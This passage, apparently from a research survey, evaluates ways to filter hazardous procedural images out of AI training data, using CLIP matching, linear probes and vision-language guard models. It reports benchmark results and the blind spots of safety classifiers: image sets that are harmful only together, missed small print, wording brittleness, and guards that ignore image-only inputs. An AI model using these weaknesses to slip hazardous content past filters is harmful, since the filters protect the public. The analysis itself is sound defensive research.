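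*End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) describes a system that writes assembly manuals. Each step gets one page, with the new part highlighted, a dotted path for its movement, a written instruction, and, where needed, notes on tools and turning the work over. An automated judge found that pages conveyed fewer of the items on a checklist when either the text or the path was removed. Sixteen such pages shrunk onto a poster would put a complete set of instructions in a single image file.

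The formal argument doesn't apply to these images, because a hazardous poster and a harmless one differ in what they show. They are the fifth that the earlier calculation treated as distinctive, although nobody has measured the true share. They are probably the most valuable images to remove, since one file can show the whole process. Much of the difference between posters will be in the printed words, which software can extract, but wordless drawings like those in a flat-pack furniture leaflet require a model that can follow the steps in the pictures.

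### Which unit to score

A filter can score single images, or it can score something larger.

| Unit scored | What it adds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Nothing beyond the pixels, which may include labels | An image classifier |
| Page | Caption, headings and nearby text | Saved pages with the images still in place, and a way to combine text and image scores |
| Slide deck or gallery | The order of steps, and names given on other slides | Files kept together in order, and a model that accepts many images |
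| Clip | Movement, speech and a short sequence | Several frames and a transcript |
| Whole video | Title, description and the full sequence | Frames from the whole length, and a rule for combining clip scores |

The indistinguishability argument also helps with this choice. If a classifier can't determine from a centrifuge photograph whether the procedure is hazardous, a model trained on the photograph alone can't learn much that is hazardous from it. The danger comes from training on the photograph together with the text. A sensible default is therefore to score everything that appears together in one training example. That means the page for an illustrated web document, and the image with its caption for a dataset of captioned images. A developer who replaces the captions should score the new ones too.

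The default fails when a procedure is spread over several examples. If a developer cuts a slide deck into separate images, each may look harmless while the set shows every step. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 1,434 sets of images that are harmless one by one and harmful together, covering subjects such as self-harm and regulated goods. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% of the harmful sets in the test when each set was pasted into one picture. GPT-5.4 caught 59% when it received the images pasted together and 76% when it received them separately, so a deck is better scored as a set of separate images than as one combined picture.

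The team trained an eight-billion-parameter model for the task. It caught 92% of hazardous sets but also flagged about 10% of harmless ones. If one deck in 10,000 were hazardous, only about one in 1,000 of the decks it flagged would be. Scoring images together supplies the signal that a single picture lacks, but when hazards are rare, most flags are still false alarms.

For video, the best unit to score first is probably a clip with its transcript. *MCBench* (2026) has scenarios in which the safety label depends on the combination of an image, a sound and a spoken sentence, and a filter that looks at single frames would miss the sound and the speech. Each clip should be scored with its title and description, since they may be the only place where the uploader names the subject. How many frames to sample is a separate question, mostly one of cost.

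A developer can score one unit, such as a clip, and remove another, such as the whole video. Deleting a two-minute passage from an hour-long lecture keeps 58 minutes of useful material, but the rest of the lecture may repeat the method on a slide. I would rescore the remainder before cutting only the clip, and drop the whole video if the remainder still crosses the threshold.

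## How well does zero-shot matching with CLIP pick out technical images?

CLIP can probably separate laboratory pictures from holiday photographs, but it is much worse at telling apart pictures of the same equipment in different uses. Most of the evidence comes from tests on pets, aircraft and car parks, so applying the results to technical images takes some guesswork. Zero-shot detection is attractive because the developer only has to describe the unwanted category in a phrase, without collecting hazardous examples.

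### How the scoring works

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP. The researchers collected 400 million captioned images from the web and used them to train an image encoder and a text encoder together, in batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Training moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

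To score an image x against a phrase t, a program runs each through its encoder, which gives the embeddings f(x) and g(t). It then calculates their cosine similarity:

s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a closer match. In practice the scores fall in a narrow band, so the program usually compares several phrases with a softmax, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

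p(k | x) = exp(s(x, tₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, tⱼ) / τ)

The temperature, τ, determines how much a small difference in similarity matters. CLIP learns it during training, and Radford and colleagues set its minimum at 0.01. The filter flags an image if the share for the unwanted phrase exceeds a threshold.

Here are invented similarities for two photographs, with the shares that follow from them at τ = 0.01:

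| Phrase | Kettle photo: similarity | Kettle photo: share | Cat photo: similarity | Cat photo: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of someone descaling a kettle" | 0.27 | 73% | 0.16 | 84% |
| "a photo of someone filling a kettle" | 0.26 | 27% | 0.14 | 11% |
| "a photo of an empty kitchen" | 0.22 | 0.5% | 0.13 | 4% |

The developer encodes the phrases once and reuses them for every image, so extra phrases add almost no computation. Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 phrasings, such as "a photo of a big…" and "a photo of a small…". On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of animals and objects, this was almost 5 percentage points more accurate than using the category name alone. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

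### Why a corpus is harder than a benchmark

Every image in ImageNet belongs to one of the 1,000 categories, so the right phrase is always on the list, but no such list exists for a web corpus. In the table, the cat photo gets a higher share for descaling than the real descaling photo does, because the softmax divides 100% among three phrases even though none of them describes a cat. Adding "a photo of a cat" would fix that case, but the corpus also contains bus timetables, wedding cakes, X-rays and other subjects that would need their own phrases.

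The shares also depend on which alternative phrases the developer includes. Removing the phrase about filling a kettle raises the kettle photo's share for descaling from 73% to 99%.

The developer could skip the softmax and put a threshold on the raw similarity. A threshold of 0.2 would separate the two photographs in the table, but the right threshold varies with the subject. In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity between images and phrases written for their correct categories averaged 0.265 for pets but only 0.186 for satellite images. A threshold of 0.22 would accept the typical pet match but reject the typical satellite match. The developer would therefore need labelled examples to set a threshold for each kind of image.

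Neither number is a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often the label is correct. The softmax does not account for the base rate. If a share of 99% did mean a 99% chance of a hazard when hazardous and harmless images were equally common, the odds would be 99 to 1. When only one image in 10,000 is hazardous, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/9,999, and the chance of a hazard falls to about 1%.

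### Fine distinctions and unfamiliar subjects

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP on 27 datasets with a simple classifier trained on labelled images, using features from an older network. CLIP did better on 16, but trailed by more than 10 points at identifying flower species and aircraft variants. They also found it weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in tissue samples. Its accuracy could be close to chance at judging the distance to the nearest car.

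However, CLIP beat the same classifier by more than 20 points at identifying car models, a task that requires distinctions as fine as those between aircraft variants. Radford and colleagues suspect that such differences mostly reflect how much relevant material each system was trained on. Web captions often name a car but seldom the stage of a laboratory procedure, so technical images probably resemble the harder cases.

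CLIP also performed poorly on handwriting. It recognised only 88% of handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a basic statistical model working directly on the pixels. The team searched the training data and found almost no images similar to the test digits. This weakness matters when screening laboratory photographs that contain handwritten labels.

A test on surveillance footage is closer to the problem a filter faces. Researchers wrote captions for 515 images from 12 video sequences and had CLIP choose among at least six for each image. CLIP chose correctly 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time. Its results were close to random when it had to detect whether a small feature was present, such as a person standing in a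 corner.

A hazard filter would face near misses constantly, since most pictures that resemble a hazardous procedure show a harmless one.

### Categories hidden by a good average

A filter depends on CLIP's accuracy in one category, which can be far below its average. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, broke down a mid-sized CLIP model's ImageNet results by category. With bare category names as phrases, overall accuracy was 64.1%, but the model got every image wrong in ten of the 1,000 categories, so a filter for any of those ten would have a recall of zero.

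Some of these failures may come from ambiguous names. ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds, for example, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Using the 80 phrasings raised overall accuracy to 68.2%, but accuracy on the five worst categories stayed at zero. A larger CLIP model with the same phrasings reached 75.4% overall and averaged 3.2% on its ten worst categories.

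Shao and colleagues also devised a way to find weak categories without labelled images. They used CLIP's own guesses to sort the images into categories. For each category, they took the average similarity between its images and its own phrase, then subtracted the highest average similarity to any other category's phrase. A small or negative margin suggests that the category is weak. They then asked a language model for fuller descriptions of the categories that looked weakest. These descriptions and a better weighting of the phrasings raised the mid-sized model's accuracy on its ten worst categories to 5.2%, which would still be useless in a filter. The margin also requires a closed list of categories.

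### Details, word order and relations

A hazardous procedure may have no common name, so a developer might describe what it looks like instead. CLIP matches images to such descriptions poorly. Xue and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP on three datasets, using either category names or descriptions of visible details, such as a red beak and striped wings. Average accuracy was 78% with names and 24% with descriptions alone. When CLIP had to pick a phrase with both the right name and the right detail, it was right 2% of the time, though that test presumably offered many more wrong answers.

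The similarity scores show the same pattern. Replacing the correct category with a wrong one lowered the score by an average of 0.059, while adding a detail from another category, such as blue wheels on a bird, lowered it by only 0.002.

CLIP is also poor at matching each property to the right object. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether it could choose between two captions, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", for computer-generated scenes with two objects. It chose correctly 50% to 58% of the time on three datasets, where guessing gives 50%. On real photographs, a smaller CLIP model chose the correct description of how two objects were related 63% of the time. CLIP may therefore give nearly the same score to "pouring milk into tea" and "pouring tea into milk".

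The training method is a plausible explanation. To match a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere with its caption, CLIP only has to score that caption above the others in the batch. Hardly any of those will contain the same words in a different order, so a list of the objects and colours is usually enough to identify the right caption.

### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a phrase can alter which images CLIP ranks highest. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, November 2025) tested seven CLIP-style models with 190 queries from a video search competition. Each model ranked about a million still frames for each query. Tran and Rossetto then altered the query and measured how much the ranking changed.

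Paraphrasing the query or using synonyms changed the results a lot, even though the meaning stayed the same. Cutting the query down to its keywords also had a large effect, and adding a full stop at the end changed the results somewhat. Shuffling the keywords had less effect than removing the other words, which fits the evidence that CLIP largely ignores word order.

Tran and Rossetto did not measure how many of the retrieved frames were correct, so a different ranking may not be a worse one. Users' typing errors also don't matter for a filter, because its developer fixes the phrases in advance. But the developer still has to choose among phrases that would remove different images, and has no good way to tell which is best without labelled examples. Radford and colleagues had an easier task because they could check CLIP against thousands of labelled images while developing it, which they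 acknowledge is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting.

### Small images

CLIP models commonly take a square image 224 pixels on each side. Shrinking a whole A4 page to that height makes each pixel cover about 1.3 millimetres of paper and leaves a printed lower-case letter one or two pixels tall. The best-performing model in the original paper takes 336 pixels, which makes the same letter two or three pixels tall. CLIP can recognise large, digitally produced text, but it can't read text this small, and it would also be unable to read the labels on a detailed diagram.

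Cropping helps because each piece fills the whole input. Xue and colleagues take random crops covering between 10% and 75% of the image and match them as a set against a list of descriptions. This makes CLIP respond more to local details, but each crop needs its own embedding, so encoding ten crops takes about ten times as much computation as encoding one image.

### What newer encoders change

Google's SigLIP 2, released in 2025, addresses two of these problems. It belongs to a family of encoders that score each image and phrase separately, using a sigmoid function instead of a softmax:

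p(match | x, t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x, t) / τ + b)))

Here b is an offset the model learns in training. The scores no longer have to add up to 1, so a photograph of a cat can score low on every phrase about kettles. But the scores still reflect the mix of matching and mismatched pairs in training, not the base rate in the developer's corpus, so the developer would still need to check the threshold against real data. Some versions of SigLIP 2 accept images 512 pixels on each side. At that size, a letter on the A4 page gets three or four pixels, which is better but still makes it hard to read.

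Newer text encoders also make the wording less critical. The steadiest models in Tran and Rossetto's test included FARE2-H14, which was trained to withstand changes to individual characters, and EVA02-L14, which uses a large language model to encode the phrase. Changes in wording still affected both. EVA02-L14 handled paraphrases better than the other models but did poorly when the query was cut to keywords.

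### Using the embedding without the phrase

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that many of them concern how CLIP matches images to phrases. An image's embedding may contain the right information even when the matching fails.

Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's embeddings while the model stays fixed. One probe was trained to identify the colour of the cube in a scene, another the colour of the sphere, and so on. The test scenes contained combinations of colour and object that were not in the training data. On the three datasets where CLIP had chosen captions almost at random, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 12% or 25% of the time, depending on the number of colours or other properties.

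The team trained a version of CLIP's encoders to recognise the colours without linking them to objects, to test whether a probe could work out the answer from just a list of the objects and colours present. Probes on this version's image embeddings reached only 66%, compared with 96% for the original.

They also tried a harder task, in which the probe had to find a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Other objects share the target's colour or its shape, so only the combination identifies it. The probe was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while matching against phrases stayed at chance.

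If the information is present in both embeddings, a small correction might line them up. The team trained a single matrix, A, to transform the text embedding before the comparison. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, the score becomes f(x) · A g(t). During training, they used captions with swapped properties as wrong answers. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in CLIP, and raised accuracy on the three datasets to between 94% and 97%.

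The gains on real photographs were smaller. Accuracy on relations between objects rose from 63% to 82% after training the matrix on a standard set of captioned photographs, and to 78% after training it on captions from the web. The method leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so a developer who has already stored them for a corpus would not have to recompute them.

This correction has limits. The probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes, and laboratory benches are usually crowded. The corrected model also became slightly worse at recognising single objects. And it isn't easy to generate perfectly labelled images of hazardous procedures, as it is with coloured shapes.

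For a filter, CLIP may work better as a feature extractor than as a zero-shot classifier. With two phrases and embeddings of length 1, the softmax share exceeds its threshold exactly when f(x) · (g(t₁) − g(t₂)) exceeds some fixed number. The zero-shot filter is therefore a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights come from the text encoder, whereas a linear probe learns them from labelled images. LAION's nudity detector also learns from labelled embeddings, but it uses a small neural network.

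Radford and colleagues found that, on most of their datasets, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points lower than a linear probe trained on the same model's embeddings with all the available labels. They estimated that a probe needed a median of 5.4 labelled examples per category to match the zero-shot result, with a range from less than one to 184 across datasets. For flowers and satellite images, a single example per category worked better than the category's name. The same may be true of unusual technical subjects, in which case even a few good examples would work better than a carefully written phrase.

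A trained probe can be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of image. Training one on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on other collections of the same kinds of object, including sketches. A probe trained on clean textbook diagrams might do worse on phone photographs of a whiteboard. No probe can recover small print that was lost when the image was shrunk, or context that was never in the picture.

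### Searching with example images

A developer can also compare new images directly with reference images. The simplest version needs no training. The developer collects some reference images, labels each one unwanted or harmless, and gives each new image the label of the reference image most similar to it.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on guns. Their references were 500 Flickr pictures with tags such as "rifle" and "pistol", and 500 tagged as common animals and household objects. They then classified about 4,000 ImageNet pictures of guns and 10,000 from ten harmless categories, including koalas, car wheels and snow ploughs.

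On unaltered images, a standard CLIP model caught 99.1% of the guns but wrongly flagged 16.4% of the harmless pictures. In a corpus of a million images, 100 of them showing guns, a filter with those rates would catch about 99 of the gun images and discard about 164,000 harmless ones.

Part of the problem may be that the harmless references covered too few subjects. They included cats, chairs and wallets but no vehicles, so the nearest match for a snow plough could easily have been an outdoor picture with a gun in it. This is the same problem as the missing cat phrase, and a larger, more varied set of harmless references should reduce it. In the team's similar test on pornography, where the harmless references came from the same dataset as the test images, CLIP caught 99.4% of the explicit pictures with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. LAION's detector caught 99.6% with a false-positive rate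 of 1.8%, but it was trained on 240,000 images, while the CLIP search used about 1,000.

Guns are an easy case for this method. They have a distinctive shape, Flickr users had already labelled hundreds of examples, and ImageNet pictures tend to show their subject prominently. None of the ten harmless categories looks much like a gun, and the test had no toy pistols or power drills that could be mistaken for one. A photograph of someone loading a centrifuge is harder to classify because its closest matches will be other photographs of people loading centrifuges, regardless of what is in the tubes.

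## Do vision-language safety models do better?

Vision-language safety models do better than older filters on the kinds of content that websites usually moderate, but their published tests don't show that they can recognise weapons-relevant procedures. As with CLIP, a developer can describe a new hazard to a guard model in words, but the description can be much more detailed. This helps only if the model can apply the description correctly to technical images.

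### How a guard model works

Most image guards are small VLMs fine-tuned on labelled examples. The user prompts the model with a written policy and an image. The model returns a rating (safe or unsafe), usually the category of rule that the image breaks, and sometimes a reason. To filter a corpus, a developer runs the model on every image and has a program read the ratings.

A guard model processes every word of the policy alongside the image, whereas CLIP compresses a whole description into one embedding. The policy can therefore run to several pages and include exceptions. For example, it could ban pictures that show how to descale a kettle but allow kettle adverts and photographs of limescale. The developer can add a category by writing another paragraph of the policy.

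Some guards also give a score, so the developer can choose a threshold. Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, describe a Google guard that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether an image violates a policy. The score compares the log-likelihoods of the two answers, L(yes) and L(no):

score = (exp(L(yes) / T) + α) / (exp(L(yes) / T) + exp(L(no) / T) + 2α)

The user sets T, which determines how strongly the difference between the two answers affects the score, and α, which pulls the score towards 0.5. With T = 1 and α = 0, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 10% produces a score of 0.75.

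### LlavaGuard

*LLAVAGUARD* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety model built specifically to check images, including those in training datasets. Two of the team had also worked on Q16. The default policy has nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. Each category lists what an image should not contain and what it can contain.

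The weapons category, O6, bans illegal weapons shown in a way that promotes violence, the use or trafficking of illegal drugs, and the promotion of alcohol or tobacco. It also bans content about making illegal substances, but allows educational material on manufacturing if it is too general to follow as instructions. This is the closest the policy comes to banning procedural hazards, and the team doesn't report a separate score for this rule. In the published examples, LlavaGuard rates a soldier with a rifle at what looks like a checkpoint as safe and a person drinking alcohol as unsafe.

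The team started from an existing collection of photographs with moral ratings and added pictures from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100 images. People then labelled each image with a category and a rating. A language model wrote the reasons for these labels, but it received the labels first so that it would justify the right answer. The dataset has 5,466 samples, 824 of them reserved for testing. The two versions of the model, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, each took less than four hours to fine-tune on five A100 chips.

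To teach LlavaGuard to follow policy changes, the team took images labelled unsafe, declared the relevant category acceptable, and changed the label to safe. They also made samples in which they declared up to three unrelated categories acceptable and kept the label the same. These samples should keep the model from answering "safe" whenever the policy contains an exception.

The policy exception rate (PER) is the share of exceptions that a model gets right. The policy exception score (PES) combines it with balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe images and on unsafe ones:

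PES = 2 × PER × accuracy / (PER + accuracy)

Helff and colleagues report the PES, and the PER in the last column follows from the formula.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | PES | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 89.9% | 89% |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5B | 88.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% | 77.3% | 82% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 27.0% | 17% |
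| OpenAI's moderation service | 66.9% | 45.2% | 47.5% | 60.2% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% | 66.9% | 100% |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the measure. The right answer to every exception is "safe", so a model that rates everything safe gets a perfect PER. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision rated almost everything safe and still got a higher PES than ImageGuard, which caught most of the unsafe images. A more serious limitation for a hazard filter is that the test never adds a rule against something new. Every exception allows something the model has already learned to detect.

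LlavaGuard also had an advantage because its test images came from the same collection and labelling process as its training images. A later 7B version had an F1 score of 80% on its own benchmark, but 70% and 63% on two benchmarks from other groups.

Helff and colleagues measured the small model at 0.075 seconds per image on one A100, or about 21 A100-hours per million images. The 7B model takes roughly four times as long. These speeds are practical for a few million images, but a billion would take about 21,000 A100-hours even with the small model.

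### What LlavaGuard found in real datasets

The team ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The model assigned 105,000 to one of the nine categories but rated only 20,000 as unsafe, about 1.5% of the dataset. Its false-positive rate on ImageNet therefore can't be much above 1.5%. Recall and balanced accuracy on the test set imply a rate of about 10% there, but the test set contains many borderline images, while most of ImageNet shows subjects such as dogs and furniture.

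For a rare hazard, even a 1.5% false-positive rate would mean that nearly all the flagged images were harmless.

LlavaGuard put 36,000 images in O6, many of them from ImageNet's classes for rifles and tanks. It rated 11,000 of these unsafe, more than half of all the unsafe images. It can evidently distinguish some uses of a weapon from others, which a gun detector can't do, but these are still pictures of visible weapons.

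The team also ran the original VLM, before fine-tuning, on the same images. It flagged 23,000, close to LlavaGuard's total, but these included only 22% of the images LlavaGuard flagged. Two filters can remove similar numbers of images but mostly different ones, so the number removed is a poor measure of a filter's quality.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) used LlavaGuard to clean the pretraining set of LLaVA, an open VLM. The 7B LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 of the 558,000 captioned images, or 1.4%. The team then gave LlavaGuard's written output for each flagged image to Command R+, a language model from Cohere, which also classified 7,111 of those images as unsafe.

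Separately, a text classifier called Toxic-BERT flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence. Of those, 472 belonged to images that the team had already marked for removal. The other 420, nearly half, belonged to images that the visual step had passed, and adding them brought the total to 7,531 pairs. This supports running separate filters on text and images.

Command R+ worked from LlavaGuard's description, so it could catch bad reasoning in a verdict but could not tell whether LlavaGuard had misread the image. Nor could it find images that LlavaGuard had missed. Kanjula and colleagues leave checking the accuracy of the removals to future work, and didn't train a model on the cleaned data to see whether its behaviour changed. The audit shows that a small team can run a guard model over half a million images, but it doesn't establish how many of the 7,531 pairs deserved removal.

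### Other guards, and what they judge

Meta has released two guard models that accept images. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes the older one, and Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page reproduces the model card for its successor. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* card describes a third guard, and *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fourth that also takes video and audio. Each row of the table uses a different test, so the scores don't show which model is better.

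| Guard | Parameters | Categories | Training data | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.5 or 7 billion | Nine, including weapons or substance abuse | 4,571 labelled samples | 89% or 91% balanced accuracy on its own test |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion | 13, including indiscriminate weapons | 22,500 prompts with images and 40,034 chatbot responses | F1 of 0.73 on prompts, 0.94 on responses |
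| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | The same 13, plus one for text only | Its predecessors' data plus multi-image and multilingual samples, about three-quarters text only | F1 of 0.38 on responses about one image, 0.52 about several |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | Sexual, dangerous and violent content | About 10,000 AI-generated images per category, 120,000 web images and a set of borderline cases | F1 of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85 |
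| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | 4 billion | NVIDIA's general safety list | About 86,000 samples | F1 of 0.87 on VLGuard, a public benchmark |
| OmniGuard | 3 or 7 billion | Taken from the datasets it combines | More than 210,000 samples of text, images, video and audio | Average F1 of 0.75 on three image benchmarks |

Llama Guard 3 Vision looks like the best match for a CBRN filter because its "indiscriminate weapons" category explicitly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its F1 in that category was 0.995, higher than in any other, but this score is for judging a chatbot's written reply to a question about an image. Every category definition begins with the word "Responses", and the text of the reply is usually enough to classify it.

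The model almost never flags an image that comes without text. Helff and colleagues measured a recall of 0.6%, Zhu and colleagues found that it rated every image in three benchmarks as safe, and *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.5% on another set. One possible cause is the training set, which Chi and colleagues enlarged with text-only conversations attached to dummy images. These may have taught the model to rely on the words.

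Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page describes Llama Guard 4 as "not designed to perform image-only classification". Someone who used either model to screen a folder of images would probably see very few of them flagged, leaving the corpus nearly unfiltered.

A developer could work around this by having a VLM describe each image and passing the description to a text guard, but the filter would miss anything the description left out.

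Even on conversations, published recall figures vary widely. Chi and colleagues reported that Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 92% of harmful responses. On the newer model card, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 41% on responses about a single image, 10 points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision, which implies 31% for the older model. Meta built both tests. The newer one weights every category equally, but this explains little of the difference, since Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of about 0.7 or more in every category of the earlier test, so the newer test must be much harder.

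ShieldGemma 2 judges standalone images, and its policy on dangerous content bans, among other things, images that help people do harmful things such as building firearms. Google generated the training images from prompts that combined topics, settings and art styles. The sample prompt in the paper is for a pointillist painting of a gunman in a crowded market. Such pictures are less suitable for training a model to enforce that ban, because it can learn to recognise violent scenes from them without learning to recognise instructions.

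For real photographs, Zeng and colleagues sampled a collection of about 10 billion captioned web images and ran a text safety classifier on the captions. They kept images whose captions had at least a 10% estimated chance of breaking a rule, then chose 120,000 of those at random. This method finds unsafe pictures efficiently, but it misses most dangerous images with bland captions, which are the ones a visual hazard filter is most needed to catch.

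ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 0.94 on dangerous content, but two-thirds of the test images were dangerous, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.80. On images from an outside benchmark, the model wrongly flagged 11% of those that didn't break the dangerous-content policy. Its developers say it isn't meant to handle harm that comes from combining a picture with text printed on it, which could exclude many instructional posters.

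NVIDIA published the most useful figures on how often a model wrongly flags harmless technical material. It ran Nemotron 3 on three benchmarks that it assumed to be entirely safe. The false-positive rate was 0.1% on AI2D (school science diagrams), 2.3% on MMMU (university exam questions with figures) and 5.8% on DocVQA (questions about scanned documents). At the last rate, a filter would discard 58,000 of every million harmless documents. These rates are probably lower than they would be on unfamiliar material, because Hugging Face's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* (2026) lists harmless scanned documents, charts and papers among the training data.

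### Can a developer add a technical hazard in words?

There is some evidence that guard models can follow unfamiliar policy wording. Zeng and colleagues tested LlavaGuard with its own policy and then with Google's. On dangerous content, LlavaGuard in effect flagged everything under its own policy, with 100% recall and 67% precision. Google's wording made it more selective, raising precision to 82% and lowering recall to 90%. On violence, however, recall was still 100% with Google's wording, and precision was only 40%.

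Google's policies cover subjects that LlavaGuard had already been trained on. Applying a policy on a technical procedure takes more knowledge. Suppose the policy bans instructions for descaling a kettle. A poster headed "How to descale your kettle" is easy to flag, because the printed words match the policy. To flag a photograph of someone spooning white powder into a kettle, the model has to infer that the powder is probably citric acid and that citric acid removes limescale.

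Most VLMs have probably learned that much, since the web is full of household tips. Fewer will have learned what distinguishes an obscure industrial process from a school experiment, and a small guard is likely to have learned less than a large general model. Background knowledge doesn't help if the picture doesn't show which process is under way, as with the centrifuge photograph.

The developer could write the missing knowledge into the policy by listing equipment, label names and the order of steps. For a CBRN policy, specialists would have to write that list, and it might be too sensitive to share. Fine-tuning the guard on real examples has a similar drawback, because the guard would learn what the filter is supposed to keep out of other models. The developer would then have to protect the guard's parameters.

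Developers of guard models acknowledge part of this problem. Zeng and colleagues say that ShieldGemma 2 accepts policies written by users but was trained only for its three built-in ones. Liu and colleagues identify fixed categories as a weakness of earlier guard models.

NVIDIA released the *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, a successor to Nemotron 3, in June 2026 and trained it on examples of following custom policies. Its scores on two sets of custom-policy tests ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. Asking the model to reason before answering raised its score on a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83, but lowered it on a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73. The subjects named for these tests also include tax, finance and book publishing, but not laboratory work or weapons.

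None of these guards' makers reports a score for a CBRN policy applied to images alone. A developer could test this approach with a harmless stand-in, such as a policy against vaccine production, and measure recall and the false-positive rate on labelled laboratory pictures that the guard had never seen.

### Learning to zoom in

Guards often take larger images than CLIP, which gives them a clear advantage on technical images. Nemotron 3 resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels. At that size, a printed lower-case letter on a full A4 page would be about six pixels tall, instead of one or two at CLIP's usual size. That may be enough to read ordinary print, but not a small label on a bottle at the back of a bench.

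Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, trained a VLM to look at such details more closely. They used an image generator to make 1,200 pictures with small or partly hidden hazards, divided equally among chemical, home, industrial and violence scenes. Each picture comes with an innocent-sounding question. In the chemical pictures, the danger may be a hazard label legible only up close.

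The model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, can request an enlarged crop of any part of the image before it answers. In training, it makes several attempts at each question, and the program reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than the group's average. The reward has three parts:

- 30% depends on whether the crop contains the hazard, according to a CLIP model that compares it with a list of hazard words.
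- 10% is for requesting a crop in the correct format, and only counts if the crop contains the hazard.
- 60% depends on whether another language model judges that the answer names the hazard and explains the risk.

| Model and method | Accuracy on chemical scenes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no changes | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the zoom tool but no training | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with safety training on text, no zoom | 88% |
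| Qwen2.5-VL with zoom training | 91% |
| OpenAI's o3, no changes | 69% |
| OpenAI's o3, told to list hazards first | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no changes | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to list hazards first | 76% |

The zoom tool alone hardly helped, and most of the gain also appeared with text-based training. The remaining three points amount to about two pictures if the 20% held out for testing was split evenly among the scenes. Zooming may matter more on real photographs, which can be larger and more cluttered than generated ones, but this experiment doesn't test that. Telling o3 to list the hazards before answering brought it almost to the same level and is much easier than training a new model.

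Xu and colleagues' goal also differed from that of a weapons filter, because they wanted an assistant to notice that someone might get hurt. An uncapped bottle beside a flame in a laboratory is an accident risk but may have no connection to weapons, and a tidy, well-run laboratory could be doing weapons-relevant work. A filter that confused accident risk with weapons relevance would discard safety training posters and keep competent demonstrations of weapons-relevant work.

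Every picture in the benchmark contains a hazard, so the results don't include a false-positive rate. Training also requires a list of words for what the model should find. Checking labels is the part of the method most likely to carry over, since it could help a filter read a substance's name that it would otherwise miss.

### Dedicated guards and general models

General models now perform as well as some dedicated guards. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds on three image benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter version of OmniGuard, a dedicated guard, tied with Qwen3-VL-235B, an open general model almost 80 times as large, at an average F1 of 75.2%. LlavaGuard, another dedicated guard, scored 70.9%, and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. OmniGuard was slightly more accurate overall than Qwen, at 80.4% to 77.9%.

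The tie is less surprising given that Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the explanations OmniGuard was trained on. Adding those explanations to the training labels raised the average F1 on images by only about one point. Generating an explanation for every image also slows OmniGuard down, so it may be better to generate only a rating when filtering a corpus.

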